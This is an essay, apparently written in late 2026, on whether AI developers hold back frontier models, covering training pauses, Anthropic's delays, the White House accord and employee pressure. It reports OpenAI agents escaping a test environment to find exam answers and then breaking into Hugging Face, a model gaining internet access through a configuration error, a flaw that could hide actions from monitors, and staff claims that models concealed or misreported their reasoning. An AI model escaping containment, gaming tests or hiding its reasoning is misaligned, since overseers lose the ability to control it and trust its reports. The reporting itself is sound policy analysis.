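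Anthropic also gave up less than the full four months between February and June, because any developer needs some time to test a new model and prepare it for customers. It waited roughly eight to twelve weeks between the announcement and the general release.

R&D World suggests that Anthropic was short of computing power, which may have given it a second reason to wait. Its chatbot had been unavailable for more than 1 per cent of the previous 90 days, and three days before the announcement the company had stopped subscribers from using their accounts with some outside tools. A company that can't serve many more customers loses less by withholding an expensive model.

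The partners could check whether Mythos was dangerous. Mowshowitz admitted that he was taking Anthropic's word for much of its account, but reasoned that some of the world's biggest technology firms were cooperating and that a false claim would quickly have backfired. The size of the danger was harder to judge. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, pointed out that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with conventional tools for finding flaws or reported how often it raised false alarms.

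Rivals did not clearly follow Anthropic in holding back models. Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, the day after the announcement, but it ranked below models already on sale from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so Meta had much less reason to withhold it. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June, but at the government's request. In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

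By then defenders had had about six months since the announcement to prepare. They would have had some of that time anyway, since Anthropic's decision did not determine when a Chinese developer would catch up. The decision did give defenders weeks in which they had Mythos and most attackers did not, although according to Tech Trenches an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement.

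Mythos is therefore mainly an example of useful delay. It is also a modest example of a developer stopping alone. The duties to delay in Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this, because they apply only to models that can automate AI research, and Anthropic says even its November model could not. But the company held back a product rather than its research, and it did so while it was ahead of its competitors, which is when a developer has the most room for precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

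### OpenAI stops training twice

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity exam, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI had also found signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety framework.

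OpenAI said that moving to safer research systems had caused significant costs and delays. Its new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, later said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. Mia Glaese, its head of research, told reporters that the company was committed to higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

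OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 16 days after announcing the pause. Within weeks, the businesses that Ramp tracks were spending more on Astra than on Claude Fable. Astra might have come out earlier without the pause, but OpenAI did not lose its market position.

The second pause came later that month, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and sent teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

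OpenAI later said that this eleven-day pause came "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, but gave no figure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during the pause.

Outsiders could check only part of this. OpenAI published its main account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. Earlier in the year, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

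These pauses are weak evidence that norms restrain developers. OpenAI was repairing systems that had just failed, and further break-ins could have brought lawsuits and stricter regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the break-ins. If so, concern about safety was not enough to make OpenAI pause until an accident had shown the consequences of carelessness.

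OpenAI briefly stopped while its competitors continued. It most likely did so because it had come to see carelessness as worse for itself, which is one reason a developer might stop without expecting others to follow.

### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the growth of AI capabilities. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident, but were more capable, could take over the entire internet.

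He had not favoured slowing down in 2023, because he thought researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He argued that current models would give them plenty to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. New York time. Elon Musk replied an hour later that "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier joint calls for a slowdown.

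In Bicchieri's terms, the four men had given one another some evidence of a normative expectation, because each had said in public that developers ought to go more slowly. They had not yet created an empirical expectation, since nobody had seen a rival slow down because of the agreement. They also had not settled how slowly developers would have to go.

Amodei made one firm promise that did not depend on the others. Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access, similar to employees' access, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He wrote in November that this work had begun. The arrangement is an example of a norm changing everyday practice, and it could make larger promises easier to check.

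Two days later, Altman said OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", an argument that training would be safe, before reinforcement learning that it expected to make a model much more capable. He wrote that pacing would mean accepting slower progress than the company could otherwise achieve, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

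OpenAI also made a sacrifice, at least on paper, by postponing its stock market listing. In an interview released on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said the company had too much safety work to do to list its shares in 2026. But by the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay put off the public scrutiny of a listing without stopping its fundraising.

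David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Amodei had already set a limit on how far he would go, writing that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.

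### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company developing frontier models agreed to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from breaking into other systems;
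- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outsider assess them too;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, though the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. They did not choose a common auditor or a single way of testing models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

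A company could follow all of the accord's terms and still train its next model as fast as it liked, provided its controls worked. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were already accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord's main advantage is its breadth. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and xAI had stayed outside the Frontier Model Forum, but both signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Nvidia's presence could matter because developers need its chips, but the accord's four steps do not require it to withhold chips from a developer that ignores the steps.

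Trump also undercut the idea of restraint at the signing, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. In the repeated game, a belief like this was enough to end a truce. OpenAI launched a new personal assistant and other products the same day.

The accord is an attempt to change everyday practice, and the December agreement to hire auditors by the end of the year gives it some substance. But the companies have not yet had to give up much to comply, so nobody knows how they would treat an auditor who wanted them to delay a model.

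### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

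Anthropic is using the delay partly to protect model weights from theft. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. These people could otherwise have worked on making models more capable, so moving them may set the company back as much as the delay does.

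Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and are usually 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, the delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. These fractions assume the company makes no progress during the delay, but it can still do research and improve its existing models.

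Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future ones more capable, though it may use it immediately for safety work. If a company finished such a model every seven weeks, its researchers would have the newest model for five of those weeks and use the previous one for the other two. This would slow them down only to the extent that the new model was better than the old one.

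A third measure, delaying the release of finished models, may be the most expensive. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of some new advanced models until its safeguards improve, and that Amodei says such setbacks have caused "costly delays". A finished model earns little until its general release, whereas a delay to pretraining affects sales only much later.

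None of these measures depends on what rivals do, so they go beyond the duties to delay in Anthropic's scaling policy. Anthropic is stopping part of its work for at least a few weeks without its rivals doing the same.

OpenAI published its own statement the same day. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. It also complained that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards. But it didn't announce a new delay or match Anthropic's waiting period.

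### What the sceptics say

Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software engineer, doubts that the delay means much. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety research during the 14 days.

The company's embedded evaluators could in principle check both. Amodei says that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but he has not said that anyone will record how staff use a new model during the waiting period or publish the results. He also concedes that people shouldn't rely only on big technology companies to regulate themselves. He uses this to argue for legislation, including his five principles, but it applies equally to his own company's promises.

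The evidence that Anthropic delayed training is stronger than the evidence that the delay was a sacrifice for safety. Anthropic had already told investors, in the share prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. But the weights are the company's most valuable property, so it might have protected them without any concern for the public.

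The second complaint is that Anthropic put off a training run that customers could not see but kept releasing products. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Amodei's answer is that he never defined pacing as halting training or technical progress. In September he wrote that progress would still seem fast. His position is consistent, but it makes the promise hard to test, because a developer that had not slowed down at all could say the same.

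Tech Trenches also observes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 tended to come close to a product launch or financial event. The November essay appeared 11 days after the listing. Anthropic makes so many announcements that some would fall close to such events anyway, and Tech Trenches says it can't prove that anyone planned the timing.

The share price also doesn't show whether the delay cost Anthropic anything. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day because the index provider MSCI was adding it, and investors could have read about the delay five weeks earlier.

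Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for not doing enough about safety, but he doesn't think its restraint is a pretence. He says it sometimes does the right thing even when that does the company real short-term harm, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. That describes 2026 fairly well. Anthropic chose to refuse the Pentagon and to withhold Mythos from general release, but the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models in June.

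### Has progress slowed?

Leading developers kept releasing new models despite the calls for restraint. The table lists the main announcements about holding back alongside what OpenAI and Anthropic released.

| 2026 | Holding back | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| **18 August** | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training | |
| **3 September** | | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| **12 September** | Four industry leaders endorse a slower pace | |
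| **About 20 September to 1 October** | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; a new OpenAI personal assistant |
| **9 November** | | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| **By 17 November** | | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |
| **30 November** | Anthropic announces its training delay and waiting period | |

*The Washington Post* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

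New models came out often, and they were also better. According to Epoch AI, Astra scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and Fable 5.2, released 67 days later, scored 174. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a rise of 2 to 3 points would have been normal over that period, but Fable 5.2 scored 5 points higher than Astra. Two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, but their scores show no sign of a slowdown.

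Between 12 August and 29 October, METR interviewed Anthropic staff and studied the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80 per cent of the increase probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the data that METR considered most informative.

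If the pace of progress has doubled, delaying one training run by six weeks offsets little of the increase. Even if all progress stopped for those six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks did at the old pace. To return to that pace, Anthropic would have to slow down throughout the year.

OpenAI's figures suggest an even sharper acceleration in pretraining. In November the company published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Researchers would have expected a slowdown, given the usual relationship between computing power and loss. The figure does not contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, because a model's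 usefulness does not necessarily grow as fast as its loss falls. The loss was also measured on OpenAI's own code, and progress on other kinds of text may have been different.

Both of METR's analyses cover months before and after the September appeal, so they help explain why the companies became worried but can't show whether anyone has slowed down since. The models released in the autumn also depended on research and training that began before the appeal. Anthropic's delay would affect the models it builds from its next pretraining run, which people outside the company are unlikely to see for months. In January, Amodei has to decide whether the company is ready to begin that run or should wait longer.

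## Do AI developers share a moral order?

When Amodei decides in January whether to begin the next training run, there will be no authority over both Anthropic and its rivals that could overrule him. Durkheim thought that competitors without a common authority restrain themselves only while it suits them. His argument would not apply if AI developers already shared a moral order, which would require them to agree that the danger is real, agree on what nobody may do, and accept a body that can punish violators. At the end of 2026 they largely agree about the danger but share only a few prohibitions, and no such body exists.

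### Is the danger real?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement for experts and public figures to sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, two co-founders of xAI and Microsoft's chief technology officer. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, signed as head of Inflection. Meta's executives did not sign. Several Chinese academics did, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University.

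The centre wanted to create common knowledge that many experts took these risks seriously. Such knowledge helps a norm form, because people who think they are alone in worrying have little reason to expect restraint from others. But signing didn't require anyone to do anything differently. A developer can sincerely fear extinction and still race, on the grounds that a less careful company would otherwise build the technology first. A researcher named Marks, quoted in Fortune (2026), gave this as one reason companies keep building, along with commercial pressure.

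Employees went into more detail in "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter about the pressure on companies not to slow down alone. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would make a slowdown possible, but the employees did not call for one to begin.

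akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on 28 July, the day the letter came out. It had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed, as had Amodei. By that evening, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. The total later reached 1,324, as Willison recorded.

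The percentages probably understate how many employees agreed, since most people don't sign open letters and the count included staff with no part in research. But signing took little courage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter and that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

The wording also hid disagreements. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's break-ins or machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible, but thought this was right because it let more people sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks developers must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while his colleague Dean Ball signed without knowing whether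 one would ever be necessary.

By November some employees were more alarmed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources told her that these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

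Her sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show what share of staff agree. But it shows that people who agree about the danger can want very different things. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

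Insiders also disagree about how seriously their bosses take the risks. Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, whereas Marks said senior staff were the most concerned. Both accounts could be true if executives worry a lot but seldom act on their concerns.

### What must nobody do?

The heads of the six largest Western developers have all talked about limits, but they draw them in different places.

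- **Anthropic.** Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first, which would make stopping harder.
- **OpenAI.** The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.
- **Google DeepMind.** Hassabis has repeatedly argued that global cooperation becomes more important as AI approaches superhuman ability, according to Axios. That is an appeal to work together, not a prohibition.
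- **Meta.** Its framework requires it to stop if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and it can't reduce the risk enough. Zuckerberg sees no need for developers to act together.
- **xAI.** Musk supports a slower pace, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.
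- **Microsoft.** Suleyman said the company would not continue to develop a system that might "run away from us", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*.

Most of these limits depend on the company's own judgement. Amodei would stop if he thought safe AI was impossible, but he thinks it is possible. Employees who have seen the same models and reached the opposite conclusion can't use his rule to make him stop.

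The leaders differ most on AI that improves itself. Suleyman told The National (2025) that a system designed to improve itself, set its own goals and act with complete autonomy looks impossible to control. Amodei writes that self-improvement has already started at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". He proposes limiting its speed. Suleyman might accept that, since he objects to the combination of all three abilities, but neither man has said at what point a developer would have gone too far.

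AI developers have no agreed rule on military work either, as OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic's refusal showed. Earlier, in February 2025, Google removed from its published principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

Developers also disagree about releasing model weights for anyone to download, which some see as a public service and others as a serious risk. Days before the July letter, supporters of open models published their own letter, which Anthropic did not sign. Willison reports that Anthropic said it had never called for a ban on open models, but warned that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

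Developers agree most clearly on two narrower rules. Models should not help people make biological or chemical weapons, and they should not break into other people's computers. The White House accord covers both, and five of the six companies signed it (Microsoft did not). Developers give up little by endorsing these rules, since none of them profits from customers making chemical weapons. The rules limit what a model does, and a company with good enough safeguards can follow them without slowing down.

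In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stricter text, an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter, but none of the heads of the six companies had. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, instead promised not to build superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits", and admitted that less safe systems might develop faster. He identifies a collective action problem and asks companies and governments to coordinate, but does not say what they should forbid.

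### Are AI researchers a profession?

No existing body can punish a developer for breaking a shared rule. Under the safety accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed, each company answers to a committee of its own board. Trump said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Hindustan Times reported that he was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

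Employees might share a moral order more readily than their employers do. They move between companies, read one another's work and, as the July letter shows, can act together across company lines. If they formed an occupational group like the ones Durkheim proposed, its members could refuse to do what the group forbade, whichever company they worked for. Comparing them with doctors is a good way to judge how far they are from forming such a group, because many doctors also work for for-profit organisations.

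| | Doctors | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **Licence** | Nobody may practise without one. | A job offer is enough. |
| **Expulsion** | A medical board can end a doctor's career. | A researcher whom colleagues condemn can join a rival. |
| **Duty above the employer** | The patient's interests come first, and a doctor can cite this duty when refusing an order. | No common code. Some laws protect employees who report serious dangers. |

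The last row matters most for competitive pressure. A surgeon who skips a safety check at a hospital manager's request would risk losing their licence, and so would any replacement. An AI executive who wants to shorten a test only has to find one qualified person willing to do it.

Medicine also shows how long such authority takes to build. The American Medical Association adopted a code of ethics in 1847, but doctors in most states did not need a licence until late in the century. State governments issued the licences, so the profession did not gain its power to expel people by agreement alone. AI is changing so fast that a profession that took 50 years to organise would be far too late.

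Even the medical profession cannot always enforce its rules. The American Medical Association forbids its members to take part in executions, yet some doctors do. When North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline them, the state's highest court ruled in 2009 that the board had no power to do so, because state law required a doctor to be present. A professional body for AI researchers might also be unable to punish a member for work the government had ordered.

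### What employees can do without a licence

Researchers can also put some pressure on AI developers. Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee, then resigned on 8 September. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

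eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon feared competition would eventually push even a careful company into taking greater risks. He did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners at the time, so his resignation was more a protest against the race than a punishment for breaking a norm. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed.

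Four days later, Amodei called for a slower pace. The publicity may have encouraged him, but the reasons he gave were faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in. Resignations used as a sanction also leave the company with a more compliant staff, because each one removes somebody who might have objected to the next risky decision.

Open letters let people object while keeping their jobs. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of frontier developers asked companies not to retaliate against staff who raised concerns about risk. Some employees evidently still fear retaliation, since 267 of the 1,134 people on the July list signed anonymously, even though the two companies with the most signatories supported the letter.

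Refusing to work is the strongest of these sanctions when enough people join in. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google did not renew the contract. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The OpenAI employees were not enforcing a safety rule, however, and Altman's removal had endangered a planned sale of their shares.

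Share ownership gives employees a financial reason to side with their employer. Someone with $2 million in company shares loses $200,000 if a long pause cuts the company's value by a tenth. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price before the market opened on the day Mills published her article, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Employees could easily connect the two events, though the article may not have caused the fall. But wealth can also make people braver, since someone who has already sold $2 million in shares can afford to resign.

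Automation is a more serious threat to employees' power. Axios reported that Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. By August the company was using Mythos 5 and an unreleased model heavily for coding and other internal work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Researchers still decide what to build, so a walkout would hurt now. But Anthropic's threshold for a highly capable model includes being able to replace all the company's researchers and engineers. A company with a model that could do this could keep working through a strike, at the time when its staff had most reason to call one. Employees who want a rule that lets them refuse dangerous work therefore have to establish it while companies still need them.

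### Across the border with China

An American profession, even a strong one, would have no authority over researchers in Beijing or Hangzhou. But in December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. The commitments included setting up safety teams and testing models for weaknesses. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, noted that they closely resembled Western pledges. As with the Western pledges, follow-through has been weak, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had published a safety framework by July 2026.

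Chinese officials have started to describe the danger in terms similar to those American researchers use. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

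Agreement about the danger has not produced trust in American proposals. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and says a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Beijing could see a slowdown on these terms as a rule that keeps the United States ahead.

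Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Two governments can easily agree on human control while each is free to decide what it means. The hotline for AI incidents, which the White House announced after a summit in September, is a smaller but more definite step.

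The United States may be able to slow down somewhat without China's agreement. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, examined how an American slowdown would affect Chinese progress. Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power, which by one estimate should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers seem to keep the gap smaller by following American developers closely. They train on the answers of American models, adopt methods Americans have already tested, and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old.

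If this is right, an American slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less to learn from. If American companies held each finished model for an extra six months before releasing it, Chinese developers would also have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

ChinaTalk acknowledges that there is little evidence behind the estimate of how much China gains by copying, and the amount may be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning has cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, China will fall further behind and America will have more room to slow down, but an American slowdown will do less to slow China. Either way, a Chinese developer could still build a dangerous model, though it would take longer.

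### Do rivals need a common morality?

Durkheim's critics can reply that rivals don't have to share a morality, only some interests. The United States and the Soviet Union each thought the other's system was wicked, and they still limited their nuclear weapons. Amodei uses this comparison. Capping the number of missiles, he argues, reduced the destruction that a war could cause and left each side able to deter the other. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes four agreements he thinks rival governments could attempt, from the easiest to the hardest:

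1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons;
2. tests of models before release, possibly through a global standards body;
3. a speed limit on AI that improves itself;
4. a substantial limit on the overall pace of development, or even a pause.

The order depends on how much the two governments' interests overlap. Neither wants terrorists to have a new virus, so each gains from the first agreement even if it doesn't care about the other's citizens. The fourth agreement requires both to give up an advantage they hope to win. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers cooperation on that scale "highly unrealistic" at present.

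The Cold War suggests that overlapping interests are enough when each side can check on the other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention against biological weapons that did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's bases, and American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for years. Moral condemnation of biological weapons was, if anything, stronger than that of missiles, but it restrained the Soviet government less than inspection did.

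The missile treaty lasted three decades. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it, which is how Durkheim expected truces based on interest to end. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk from AI, so an agreement between developers could be worth having even if it failed far sooner than the treaty did.

Overlapping interests do less to restrain a developer that would rather race. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as a chance to overtake, and a government could think the same way. Such a developer might accept a ban on helping terrorists but not a limit on how fast it develops AI. A shared morality could in theory persuade it to slow down, though nothing in the leaders' present statements would persuade it to do so.

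Checking is also harder with AI than with missiles, which inspectors can count. The closest equivalent to the missile factory inspectors is the group of outside evaluators that Anthropic has let into its offices. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to The Times of Israel. The Soviet Union could not send the American inspectors home without breaking a treaty. But Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warns that this kind of AI auditing will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies make firm public commitments.
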